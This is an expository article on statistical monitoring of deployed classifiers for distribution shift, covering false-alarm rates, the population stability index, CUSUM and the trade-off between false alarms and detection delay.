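# False alarms and detection delay in monitoring deployed classifiers for distribution shift and outliers

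## Shifts, outliers, alarms and preventive stops

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a photograph of a machine part "good" or "defective". Engineers build it from labelled examples and measure its error rate on further examples from the same source. The measured rate holds for as long as new inputs come from that source. If the source changes, the classifier still returns an answer for every input, often with no outward sign that the answers have got worse. Operators therefore run a monitor beside it, which checks inputs, outputs or errors and raises an alarm when they look wrong. Monitors can raise false alarms or detect real problems late, and tuning a monitor to reduce one of these faults usually makes the other worse.

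### A lighting change on a production line

Suppose a camera photographs every part on a production line, and a classifier uses the photograph to pass or reject the part. In testing, the classifier got 5% of parts wrong. Then a technician replaces a lamp, the photographs come out darker, and the classifier gets 10% wrong, although the factory makes the same parts as before.

Problems like the one on this imaginary line are common. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) tested eight inspection models on photographs of aero-engine blades, with real changes of background, lighting and camera angle. All eight got worse, and their AUROC fell by 1.6 to 17.1 points. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random defective part as more suspicious than a random good one (50% is guessing).

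One likely cause is that many inspection models score a photograph by its distance from photographs of good parts. If those photographs all have the same lighting, a darker picture of a good part can look defective. When Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, darkened or shrank test images at random, the AUROC of two of the strongest models of this type fell from 97.7% and 96.4% to 68.1% and 62.3%. They edited the images on a computer and make no claim about real lighting, so the engine blade results are better evidence about factories.

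What doubled on the imaginary line is the classifier's *risk*, its expected loss:

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X is an input, Y its true label and f(X) the classifier's decision. The loss ℓ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the decision was, and E is the average over the process that currently generates inputs and labels. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, which the new lamp raised from 0.05 to 0.10. Other losses are often more sensible. Baitieva and colleagues note that in real production a missed defect costs far more than the rejection of a good part. A factory could therefore set the loss to 1 for a missed defect and, say, 0.1 for a needless rejection.

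The operator also has to settle on a *tolerated risk*, ε, the highest risk it will accept. Let ε be 7% on this line.

### Harmful and benign shifts

A *distribution shift* is a change, after deployment, in the process that generates a model's inputs or labels. A shift is *harmful* if it raises the model's risk above ε and *benign* otherwise. The new lamp caused a harmful shift because it raised the error rate to 10%, above the ε of 7%. A lamp that raised it to 6% would have caused a benign shift, even though the classifier would have become slightly worse.

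An older statistical classification sorts shifts by which part of the process changes. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under *label shift*, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. The lamp example is close to a pure covariate shift. A bad delivery of steel that doubles the share of cracked parts would be a label shift.

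Knowing the type of shift isn't enough to tell whether the classifier still works. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) give the example of two classes that form well-separated clouds of points, where the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%. This large label shift barely affects a model that separates the clouds. If the clouds overlap, a label shift can raise or lower the error rate, depending on the initial class shares. They conclude that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful. The type of shift still matters for the repair. *WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild covariate shifts without raising an alarm. After an alarm, it is meant to distinguish a changed relation between inputs and labels from inputs too far outside the old range.

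How bad a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much it harms a classifier. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on digits that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn across them, or were moved sideways. Only the sideways move, arguably the mildest change to a human eye, consistently raised the error rate beyond their tolerance.

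Lighting changes also have mixed effects. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 8,000 industrial inspection images, with test scenes under several lighting conditions. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), a re-run of one inspection model, reports scores on this dataset for each condition. For one version of the model, one lighting change lowered AUROC by 0.24 points and another lowered it by 6.72. These figures come from a single training run with few images per condition, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an operator can infer little about the model's performance just from knowing that the lighting has changed.

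### Three questions for a monitor

Operators use monitors to find out three things, and it is easy to take the answer to one for the answer to another.

An *outlier* is a single input that does not come from the distribution for which engineers built the classifier, such as a glove on the conveyor belt. A single outlier does not mean that the distribution has shifted. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a strange-looking input may also be a rare but legitimate member of the original distribution. They show that most detectors look for outliers only indirectly, by measuring whether the classifier is unsure or whether its internal features for the input are unusual, and an outlier may cause neither. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used its features to pick out dogs. The AUROC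 was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell dogs from cats.

Detecting a change in the distribution takes many inputs. After the lamp change, perhaps no single photograph is odd, but the average brightness of the last few hundred has clearly moved. A shift monitor compares a window of recent inputs with a reference set from before deployment. Larger windows generally catch more shifts, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports for satellite and aerial images, but the test can't run until the window is full.

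*Has the risk risen above ε?* Only this question is about harm, and a direct answer needs true labels.

Data can shift without making a classifier less accurate. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with fifteen older ones, none of which uses labels from the new data. On one dataset of census records, the classifier's accuracy was 9.4 points higher after the shift, but twelve of the fifteen older detectors raised an alarm every time. Those alarms were correct as signs that the data had changed, but all were false as warnings of harm.

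Nguyen and colleagues also explain why this kind of failure is hard to prevent. A shift changes accuracy only to the extent that it moves inputs into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but a detector that uses only inputs responds to movement anywhere. Their own detector raised no alarm on the census data, but it raised one at least 98% of the time on a bank-marketing dataset, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points and they counted the shift as benign.

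Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on images and model outputs detected the change after some delay, although the classifier's overall AUROC hardly changed.

An average may hide some harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by altering the internal numbers of two X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so that every output stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

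Alarms about changed data can still be useful. Kore and colleagues argue that where labels are slow or expensive to obtain, alarms give a hospital a cheap way to decide when to pay for a fresh evaluation. They also found that when they altered the mix of hospital sites, overall scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual diseases were more sensitive. A shift that is benign for the average patient may therefore be harmful for patients with one disease, so an operator has to choose a loss before judging whether a shift is benign.

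### What happens first, and what a monitor can use

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes the order in which information reaches a deployed model: input, decision, label, loss. Each event allows further kinds of monitoring.

| Event | On the inspection line | In lending | What a monitor can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The camera photographs a part | An applicant files an application | Flag an outlier; compare recent inputs with old ones |
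| Decision | The classifier passes or rejects the part | The lender approves or refuses the loan | Compare recent outputs with old ones |
| Label | An inspector establishes whether the part is sound | The borrower repays or defaults | Check whether the labels have become more or less frequent |
| Loss | The decision proves right or wrong | The decision proves right or wrong | Test whether the risk exceeds ε |

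An outlier flag can hold back a single part before anyone acts on the classifier's decision. A comparison of recent inputs has to wait for its window to fill, but it needs no labels. A direct test of the risk can begin only after labels arrive. An inspector might re-check a part within an hour, but a borrower may take months or years to default. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, point out that when models predict far into the future, no labels may arrive while the monitor is running.

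A monitor that measures harm therefore responds later than monitors that measure something else. Much of the research on monitoring tries to shorten this delay by estimating the risk from few labels or none, which usually requires extra assumptions.

### False alarms and late alarms

A *false alarm* is an alarm that the monitor raises when the condition it is meant to detect is absent. If that condition is a risk above 7%, any alarm while the error rate is still 5% is false, even if the lighting has changed. If the classifier rejects a good part, that is a classification error, which counts towards the risk, and not a false alarm. A monitor can also raise an alarm too late. The *detection delay* is the number of observations, or the time, between the start of a shift and the alarm.

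False alarms and detection delay both depend on one threshold. A monitor reduces its evidence to a number and raises an alarm when that number reaches the threshold. The number sometimes rises by chance when nothing is wrong, and it takes time to rise after a real shift.

Suppose an inspector re-checks every part on the line and the monitor counts the classifier's errors in each batch of 100. The classifier averages about 5 errors per batch under the old lamp and about 10 under the new one, but the count varies a lot from batch to batch. If the alarm goes off at 8 or more errors, about 79% of batches after the lamp change trigger it, so the operator usually learns of the problem within a batch or two. But about 13% of batches under the old lamp trigger it too. Raising the threshold to 12 errors cuts those false alarms to roughly 0.4% of batches, but then only 30% of batches after the change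 trigger the alarm, and the average wait for an alarm grows from a little over one batch to more than three.

A better monitor can reduce both false alarms and detection delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas needed fewer observations to detect a harmful shift when they used tighter statistical bounds with the same limit on false alarms. But once the monitor and the data are fixed, changing the threshold reduces one problem only by making the other worse. Timans and colleagues found a similar trade-off between methods on a stream with a growing share of outliers. A plain running average of the losses followed the true risk well but raised too many false alarms, while the methods with a guaranteed limit on false alarms stayed within it but took longer to react.

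*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as capping the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm while keeping the average time to a correct alarm short. Other researchers measure false alarms per check or by the average time between them, and the choice of measure greatly affects how strict a limit is.

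### Preventive stops

A *preventive stop* is a costly action that an operator takes in response to an alarm, before anyone has confirmed harm. Timans and colleagues give two examples. A manufacturer may stop the production line, and a lender may deny loans by default until someone has established whether the model still works.

If the alarm is false, the factory loses output and the lender turns away people who would have repaid. If it is late, defective parts go out to customers, or loans go to borrowers who will default. Milder responses, such as a fresh evaluation or retraining, also take money and staff time. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that, over time, engineers begin to ignore or switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms, and then a correct alarm may have no effect.

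With the threshold at 8 errors, a false alarm stops the inspection line about once every 780 parts. Raising the threshold to 12 reduces this to about once every 23,000 parts, but each lamp change then leads to about ten extra wrong decisions before the alarm sounds. Which threshold is better depends on how often lamps change, what an hour of lost production costs, and what happens when a defective part reaches a customer.

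## Counting false alarms when a monitor checks repeatedly

We can describe how often the monitor on the inspection line raises false alarms in three ways. With its threshold at 8 errors, it raises one in about 13% of batches, or once every 780 parts on average, and it is almost certain to raise at least one over 50 batches.

### Three measures and how to convert them

Suppose nothing is wrong, and let T be the number of the check at which a monitor raises its first alarm, with T = ∞ if it never raises one.

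The *per-check false-positive rate*, α, is the chance that a given check raises a false alarm. Let T be the number of checks up to and including the first false alarm. The *probability of any false alarm*, δ, is P(T ≤ m) over m checks, or P(T < ∞) if the monitor runs indefinitely. A *lifetime cap* is an upper limit on P(T < ∞). The *average run length*, γ, is the mean of T, converted from checks to observations if each check uses more than one observation.

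"Nothing is wrong" usually covers many situations, such as every error rate up to 7% on the inspection line. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) therefore defines both long-run measures by the worst case over all the distributions that could generate an unchanged stream, so δ is the highest probability and γ is the lowest mean.

If every check uses fresh data and the checks are independent, the conversion is simple:

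P(T ≤ m) = 1 − (1 − α)^m and γ = 1/α (in checks)

A test at the 5% level that runs once a day for 30 days has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

| Daily per-check rate | Chance of a false alarm in 30 days | Chance in a year | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | over 99.9% | 20 days |
| 1% | 26% | 97% | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 3% | 31% | 1,000 days |

When the average run length is 20 days, the first false alarm comes within 14 days more often than not, though the average is easy to misread as a period without false alarms.

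Checks that share data are not independent, and their false alarms tend to cluster. The expected number of false alarms in m checks is still mα, and the chance of at least one is still at most mα.

An average run length alone gives even less information about the near future. A monitor that is equally likely to raise its first false alarm on day 1 or day 1,999 has an average run length of 1,000 days. Some procedures also limit the chance of an early false alarm. The detectors that Saha and Ramdas build for an average run length of at least A keep the chance of a false alarm in the first m observations below m/A. Another option is to limit the chance of a false alarm within any m successive observations, given that none has come before. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) notes that, for a suitable m, this is a stronger requirement than a minimum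 average run length. For example, if the chance is at most 10% in any 30 days, the average run length must be at least 270 days.

A lifetime cap of δ on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is stricter still. If δ is 5%, the monitor has at least a 95% chance of never raising one, so its average run length is infinite. Independent checks with any constant false alarm rate above zero eventually raise a false alarm. An operator can turn a lifetime cap into a finite run length by starting a new capped test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of them does. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 theorem of Lorden's that this gives an average run length of at least 1/δ. A 5% cap then guarantees an average of only 20 observations before a false alarm, and guaranteeing an average of 1,000 requires a cap of 0.1%.

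### Testing many features at once

Many monitors run several tests at each check. A common design for tabular data tests each feature, such as age or income, separately. If 14 features are tested daily at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the daily chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Over 30 days, the monitor runs 420 tests and raises about 21 false alarms. Real features are often correlated, so the daily chance can be anywhere from 5%, if all the tests raise false alarms on the same days, to 70%, if no two tests ever raise one on the same day.

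The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Testing each of the 14 features at 0.05/14, or about 0.36%, keeps the daily chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however the features are correlated. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes monitoring software with this correction built in. But correcting across features doesn't account for repeating the tests every day, and after 30 days the chance of at least one false alarm is back up to about 78%.

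The correction is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap, because it allows for the worst case, in which false alarms never coincide. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) describes an alternative for searches over past data, which repeats the entire search on many reshuffled copies of the data and sets the threshold from the results. The tests in each repeated search overlap in the same way as those in the real one, so the threshold accounts for the overlap.

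### Looking again at data that keeps growing

A monitor may also re-test all the data so far each time new data arrive. In an appendix, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated how this affects an ordinary test. They generated streams of zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a lower bound on that mean. If these values were losses and 0.6 were the tolerated risk, a lower bound above 0.6 would be a false alarm. They set the permitted false alarm rate at 10%.

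Podkopaev and Ramdas compared two lower bounds on a mean. The textbook bound is the sample mean minus 1.28 standard errors, and it is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. The betting-based bound is calculated from the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against each candidate value of the mean. When they looked only once per stream, both bounds failed in no more than 10% of streams. They then recomputed the bounds as data arrived, on 1,000 streams of 1,000 observations each. The share of streams in which the textbook bound had failed at least once soon passed 10%, while the share for the betting-based bound stayed below 10%.

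Each check gives the sample mean another chance to be unusually high. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the gap between a running mean and the true mean eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors. A textbook bound is therefore certain to fail if a monitor keeps checking it for long enough.

### Why corrections over time cost power

A Bonferroni correction can make the textbook bound valid for repeated checks, but it divides δ by the number of checks, which isn't fixed for a monitor without an end date. The operator instead has to give each check a share of δ so that the shares add up to no more than δ. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two schedules, one giving check i a share of δ/2^i and the other (6/π²)·δ/i².

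Both schedules make later looks very strict. With δ at 10%, the slower schedule gives the hundredth look a false alarm rate of about 0.0006%, so an alarm requires a gap of 4.4 standard errors instead of 1.28. The halving schedule requires a gap of 11.7 standard errors at the same look.

Correcting for repeated looks lowers the bound considerably. On their simulated data, with a look every 25 observations, the uncorrected bound after 1,000 observations is about 0.02 below the sample mean. The bound is 0.06 below under the slower schedule and 0.11 below under the halving schedule. Under the halving schedule, the gap hardly shrinks after that, because each new look raises the required number of standard errors about as fast as the new data reduce the standard error. A ten-point rise in the error rate could therefore go unnoticed indefinitely.

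Part of this loss is unnecessary. The sample mean after 1,000 observations is nearly the same as after 975, so the two checks mostly fail together, but the correction treats them as if they never did. The betting-based bound avoids this unnecessary loss, and in the simulation it was tighter than the corrected textbook bounds at every sample size.

Monitoring for a fixed period simplifies the calculation, but correcting for multiple tests still makes shifts harder to detect. Suppose one of 14 features shifts by an amount that a daily test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting. If the test statistics are normally distributed and all the tests are independent, corrections have the following effect.

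| Correction | Level of each test | Chance of any false alarm in 30 days | Chance of noticing the shift on a given day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | almost 100% | 80% | 1.3 days |
| For 14 features | 0.36% | 78% | 42% | 2.4 days |
| For 14 features and 30 days | 0.012% | 5% | 12% | 8.5 days |

### The population stability index

Some monitors use a threshold that nobody derived from a false-positive rate. The *population stability index* (PSI), which lenders use to check whether their applicants have changed, is the best-known example. It sorts the values of a feature or score into B bins and compares the share of recent inputs in each bin, q_j, with the share in the reference data, p_j:

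PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) · ln(q_j / p_j)

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the population stability index to Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. In an example from the book, a value below 0.10 requires no action and a value above 0.25 may require a new model. Other users set the threshold at 0.2, which Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* treats as a severe difference. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people apply such rules without reference to error rates.

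The false-positive rate depends heavily on the number of recent inputs, n. If q_j is close to p_j, then ln(q_j / p_j) is approximately (q_j − p_j)/p_j, so

PSI ≈ Σ (q_j − p_j)² / p_j

When nothing has changed, q_j still varies by chance around p_j, with variance p_j(1 − p_j)/n. The average of each term is therefore (1 − p_j)/n. The shares p_j add up to 1, so the B terms together average

(B − 1)/n

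With 10 bins and 50 inputs, chance alone produces an average PSI of 9/50 = 0.18, almost at the 0.2 threshold. With 500 inputs the average is 0.018. For a fixed number of bins and no drift, PSI therefore falls as the sample grows, although Minitab warns that it tends to rise with sample size.

Whether PSI triggers an alarm depends on its spread as well as its average. Potgieter and colleagues note that in large samples n × PSI follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. For 10 bins and a threshold of 0.2, this gives a per-check false-positive rate of 35% at n = 50, 1.8% at n = 100 and 0.04% at n = 150.

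### PSI on days without drift

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh measured how often PSI and four other detectors raise false alarms on the Adult Income records, a table of US census data with 14 features. Each simulated day brought a random batch from the same records, so every alarm was false. PSI used 10 bins and a threshold of 0.2, and each run lasted 30 days. The table compares the PSI results, averaged over five runs, with the chi-square prediction. Singh doesn't state how the features were combined, so the prediction assumes that one feature above 0.2 was enough for an alarm and that the features are independent.

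| Batch size | Average PSI without drift, (B − 1)/n | Predicted alarm days in 30, one feature | Predicted alarm days in 30, 14 features | Alarm days that Singh found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 1.6 |

The theory explains the result at a batch size of 50 and the fall in alarms as batches grow, but it predicts far too few alarms at batch sizes of 100 and above. This is partly because the chi-square approximation understates how often large PSI values occur in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million unchanged datasets for each setting. With 10 equal bins, 100 inputs and a threshold of 0.25, 0.86% of the datasets produced false alarms, compared with the 0.30% predicted by the chi-square distribution. This error is too small to explain 12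 alarm days at a batch size of 150.

Rare and empty bins may account for more. The derivation assumes that q_j is close to p_j in every bin, which fails when a bin should hold only one or two inputs. Some Adult Income columns can't be divided into ten equal bins because most people have the same value, such as a capital gain of zero. If a bin is empty, the logarithm is undefined, so software often replaces the zero with a small number. Using 0.0001 in a bin that should hold 4% of inputs adds 0.24 to PSI, enough to cause an alarm by itself. Singh doesn't report how the study treated empty bins, so this explanation is a guess. Either way, the advice to use PSI only above about 200 inputs is specific to these data and settings. With 20 bins, for example, the average PSI without drift would be about twice as high.

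The study's account of the Bonferroni correction contradicts its own tables. It reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms for three other detectors: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, and MMD and LSDD, which compare all features together. But the tables give identical counts with and without the correction for all three detectors at every batch size. The paper gives the corrected level as 0.05 divided by 14 features, "≈ 0.007", but 0.05/14 is 0.0036, and 0.007 is 0.05/7. MMD and LSDD also need no correction for the number of features, because they test all features together. The text mentions a loss of sensitivity, but the table of detection rates contains only uncorrected results.

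A single daily test at 5% should raise a false alarm on 1.5 days in 30 on average, and one at 0.7% on 0.2 days. The three detectors average between 0.2 and 0.3 days, so both sets of rows may come from corrected runs. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is not evidence about the benefits or drawbacks of a correction.

The PSI threshold is easier to fix. For 10 bins and n inputs, a threshold of 16.9/n gives a false-positive rate of roughly 5% per check. This threshold is 0.17 at 100 inputs and 0.0017 at 10,000, where the test raises alarms about trivial changes. The fixed threshold of 0.25 can instead miss larger shifts. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated a moderate shift, PSI exceeded 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. Their own statistic tests whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerated amount, and its threshold depends on the sample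 size.

### Limiting each check or the monitor's whole life

Researchers disagree about which measure of false alarms a monitor should control. Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, argue for limiting the false-alarm rate of each check. They train a second classifier to tell recent inputs from training inputs. If nothing has shifted, its accuracy should be about 50%, so their monitor raises an alarm when accuracy over a sliding window differs significantly from 50%. With the limit set to 1% per check, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 1% at the selected times when they measured it, over 20,000 repetitions of each scenario. Their monitor also stops raising alarms when a shift ends and can respond to the next one.

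They reject a lifetime cap because a shift may begin late or grow slowly, and they argue that no monitor with a cap can guarantee to detect such a shift. They also consider a cap impractical for monitors that run for a long time. They do give a schedule that would achieve a cap, the slower of the two that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, but it can eventually make alarms impossible. Suppose the window holds 10 recent and 10 old inputs, and δ is 1%. From the 57th check onwards, the monitor can't raise an alarm even if the second classifier gets all 20 inputs right.

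Podkopaev and Ramdas defend the lifetime cap by arguing that operators watch a monitor continuously and that needless alarms cause delay and expense. Under their cap, a model whose risk stays acceptable has at least a 1 − δ chance of never triggering an alarm. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per check keeps raising false alarms for as long as it runs. Jang and colleagues call their rate manageable, but they don't report how many runs had at least one false alarm, which is the figure that matters if each alarm stops a production line.

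Saha and Ramdas prove that Jang and colleagues are partly right. If a monitor looks for any change, the new distribution could equally have been the original one, so a capped monitor must have a high chance of raising no alarm on a stream that had that distribution from the start. The monitor therefore has some chance of never detecting the change, which makes the average delay infinite. The delay can still be short with high probability, but this requires a threshold that rises slowly with time. In simulations in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025), capped methods had markedly longer average delays than methods that control the average run length.

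This proof doesn't apply to a test of whether risk exceeds a fixed ε, because a risk above ε is unacceptable whenever it begins. Such a test can still be slow to detect a late shift. When the data may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average risk since deployment, so a long good period dilutes a later rise. If the lamp on the inspection line fails after 10,000 parts and the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the average passes 7% only after another 6,667 parts. The averaging causes this delay, not the cap. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software for detecting changed data that restarts its evidence at different times, which makes it more sensitive to late changes while keeping a lifetime cap.

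All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran a betting-based monitor on the errors of forecasting models, with a nominal 5% cap on the chance of a false alarm during a run. The cap assumes that the order of the observations carries no information. On artificial streams with this property, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. On five real streams, all 135 runs raised alarms, while the cap would allow about 7 false ones. Real streams change, so some of these alarms may have been correct. But when Han and Qu fed the whole system artificial data without drift, all 60 runs still raised alarms. The errors the system produced broke the assumption, though the experiment did not identify which part of the system caused this. Detectors designed to control the average run length also raised alarms in all 135 real runs.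 Han and Qu recommend running the monitor exactly as deployed, for as long as it will operate, on data known to contain no change, and counting the alarms.

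## Detection delay and its mathematical lower limit

After the lamp change, the classifier on the inspection line gets 10% of parts wrong instead of 5%. The detection delay is the number of parts inspected between that change and the monitor's alarm. It depends on chance, on when the shift begins and on the observations just before it. Statisticians have three main ways of summarizing the delay as a single number. They have also proved how short the delay can be for a given average run length γ, the mean number of observations until a false alarm.

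### Three measures of delay

Suppose the shift begins after observation ν and the monitor raises its alarm at observation T, so the delay is T − ν.

Gary Lorden proposed the *worst-case delay* in 1971. It is the average delay for the least favourable starting point and the least favourable data before it:

sup over ν and over X₁, …, X_ν of E[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν]

The plus sign means that an alarm before the shift counts as zero delay. Moshe Pollak's *conditional average delay*, from 1985, also takes the least favourable starting point, but it averages over the earlier data, given that the monitor has not yet raised a false alarm:

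sup over ν of E[T − ν | T > ν]

In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) define *latency* as the smallest number d such that the delay reaches d with probability at most δ_D, no matter when in the monitoring period the shift begins. This measure suits a factory that ships its parts every evening and wants at most a 5% chance that a fault goes unnoticed until then. Average delay is more suitable if every extra defective part costs the factory about the same.

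The choice between Lorden's measure and Pollak's depends on what causes the shift. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, shows that Pollak's measure assumes a cause unrelated to the observations, such as a lamp that burns out, while Lorden's allows the cause to depend on them. For example, if a technician speeds up the line after a long run of good parts, the shift comes when the monitor's past data give the least sign of one. Lorden's figure is never lower than Pollak's, and critics call it too pessimistic. Moustakides replies that the two measures describe different kinds of shift, so a lower figure from Pollak's is no reason to prefer it. He also warns that simulations usually start the shift at an arbitrary time, which favours procedures designed for shifts unrelated to the data.

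### Page's CUSUM procedure

The best-known procedure for detecting a shift quickly is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. Earlier control charts judged each measurement by itself. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) points out that this made them slow to detect small changes. CUSUM instead adds up evidence across observations.

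The procedure needs the probability of each observation before the shift, f₀, and after it, f₁. Suppose an inspector re-checks every part, so each observation is either an error or a correct decision, and the operator wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. The procedure has three steps.

1. For each part, compute the *log-likelihood ratio*, Z = ln(f₁/f₀). An error is twice as likely after the shift, so it scores ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693. A correct decision is slightly less likely, so it scores ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.
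2. Add the score to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it would go negative: W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + Z_n).
3. Raise an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold b.

One error offsets about 13 correct decisions in the sum. The score averages −0.0167 per part under the old lamp, so the sum stays near zero. Under the new lamp, the score averages +0.0207, so the sum climbs until it reaches the threshold.

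Without the reset, the sum would fall to about −167 over 10,000 good parts, and after a lamp change it would need about 8,000 parts to climb back to zero. With the reset, W_n equals the total score since whichever starting point makes that total largest, so the operator doesn't have to guess when the shift began.

The operator has to choose which shift to look for. This CUSUM drifts upwards only if the error rate exceeds about 7.2%. At a steady 7% it drifts slowly down, so any alarm is due to chance. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 7% needs different scores. Tests that don't require a known post-shift distribution are a separate family.

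### Lorden's limit

The average score after the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = E₁[ln(f₁/f₀)]

It measures how much evidence one post-shift observation gives on average, in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Lorden proved that, as γ grows, every procedure with an average run length of at least γ has a worst-case delay of at least about

ln γ / D

and that CUSUM attains this limit. A later result by Tze Leung Lai, which Halme and Koivunen cite, gives the same limit for Pollak's measure.

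Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain how Lorden showed that CUSUM attains the limit. His argument uses a test that starts at a fixed observation and multiplies the likelihood ratios f₁/f₀ from there on. If nothing has changed, the product has an average of 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever reaches γ is at most 1/γ. CUSUM in effect starts such a test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of the products reaches γ. Lorden proved that if each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length to a false alarm is at least γ. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum and the threshold becomes ln γ. After a shift, the sum rises by D per observation on average, so it reaches the threshold in about ln γ / D observations.

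Lorden proved that no monitor can do better, and a rough argument shows why. Suppose a monitor reliably raises an alarm within m observations of a shift. A run of m unchanged observations will look like shifted data by chance with probability about e^(−mD), and the monitor must then raise a false alarm. To keep such false alarms to no more than one in γ observations, m must be at least about (ln γ)/D.

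### The inspection line at one false alarm per 10,000 parts

Let the error rate before the shift be 5%. The limit gives the following predictions.

| Error rate after the shift | D, nats per part | Predicted delay, γ = 1,000 | Predicted delay, γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.0038 | 1,830 parts | 2,450 parts |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 334 parts | 446 parts |
| 20% | 0.140 | 49 parts | 66 parts |

The predicted delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. When the error rate rises to 10%, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a predicted 111 parts to the delay, or between five and six extra wrong decisions per lamp change. Making them ten times rarer again would add another 111 parts.

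The size of the shift matters far more. For small shifts, D is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the error rate, so halving the change makes the delay about four times as long. A rise to 7% takes a predicted 37 times as long to detect as a rise to 20%. No threshold that keeps false alarms rare makes a small shift quick to detect, because each part provides so little evidence of it. The smaller rise causes fewer extra errors per part but more in total, because it takes so long to detect. The line makes a predicted 49 or so extra wrong decisions before it detects a rise to 7%, compared with 10 for a rise to 20%.

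All of these figures are *first-order*, meaning they include only the part of the delay that dominates when γ is extremely large. At γ = 10,000, the omitted part is still large.

### CUSUM's exact optimality and closer figures

In 1986 Moustakides turned Lorden's approximate result into an exact one that holds for every γ, not just large ones. He assumed that observations are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are known. If CUSUM's threshold gives an average run length of exactly γ, no procedure with an average run length of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay. An operator can therefore find the minimum worst-case delay by calculating CUSUM's.

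A standard approximation treats the sum as a smooth random walk. Let D₀ be the average fall in the sum per part before the shift, 0.0167 in the example. The effective threshold h then solves

(e^h − h − 1) / D₀ = γ

and the predicted delay is (h + e^(−h) − 1) / D. For γ = 10,000, h is about 5.2, well below ln γ = 9.2. The predicted delay is about 200 parts for a rise to 10%, less than half the first-order figure. It is about 710 parts for a rise to 7% and 42 for a rise to 20%. The cost of rarer false alarms hardly changes: going from γ = 1,000 to γ = 10,000 adds about 100 parts at 10%, close to the first-order 111.

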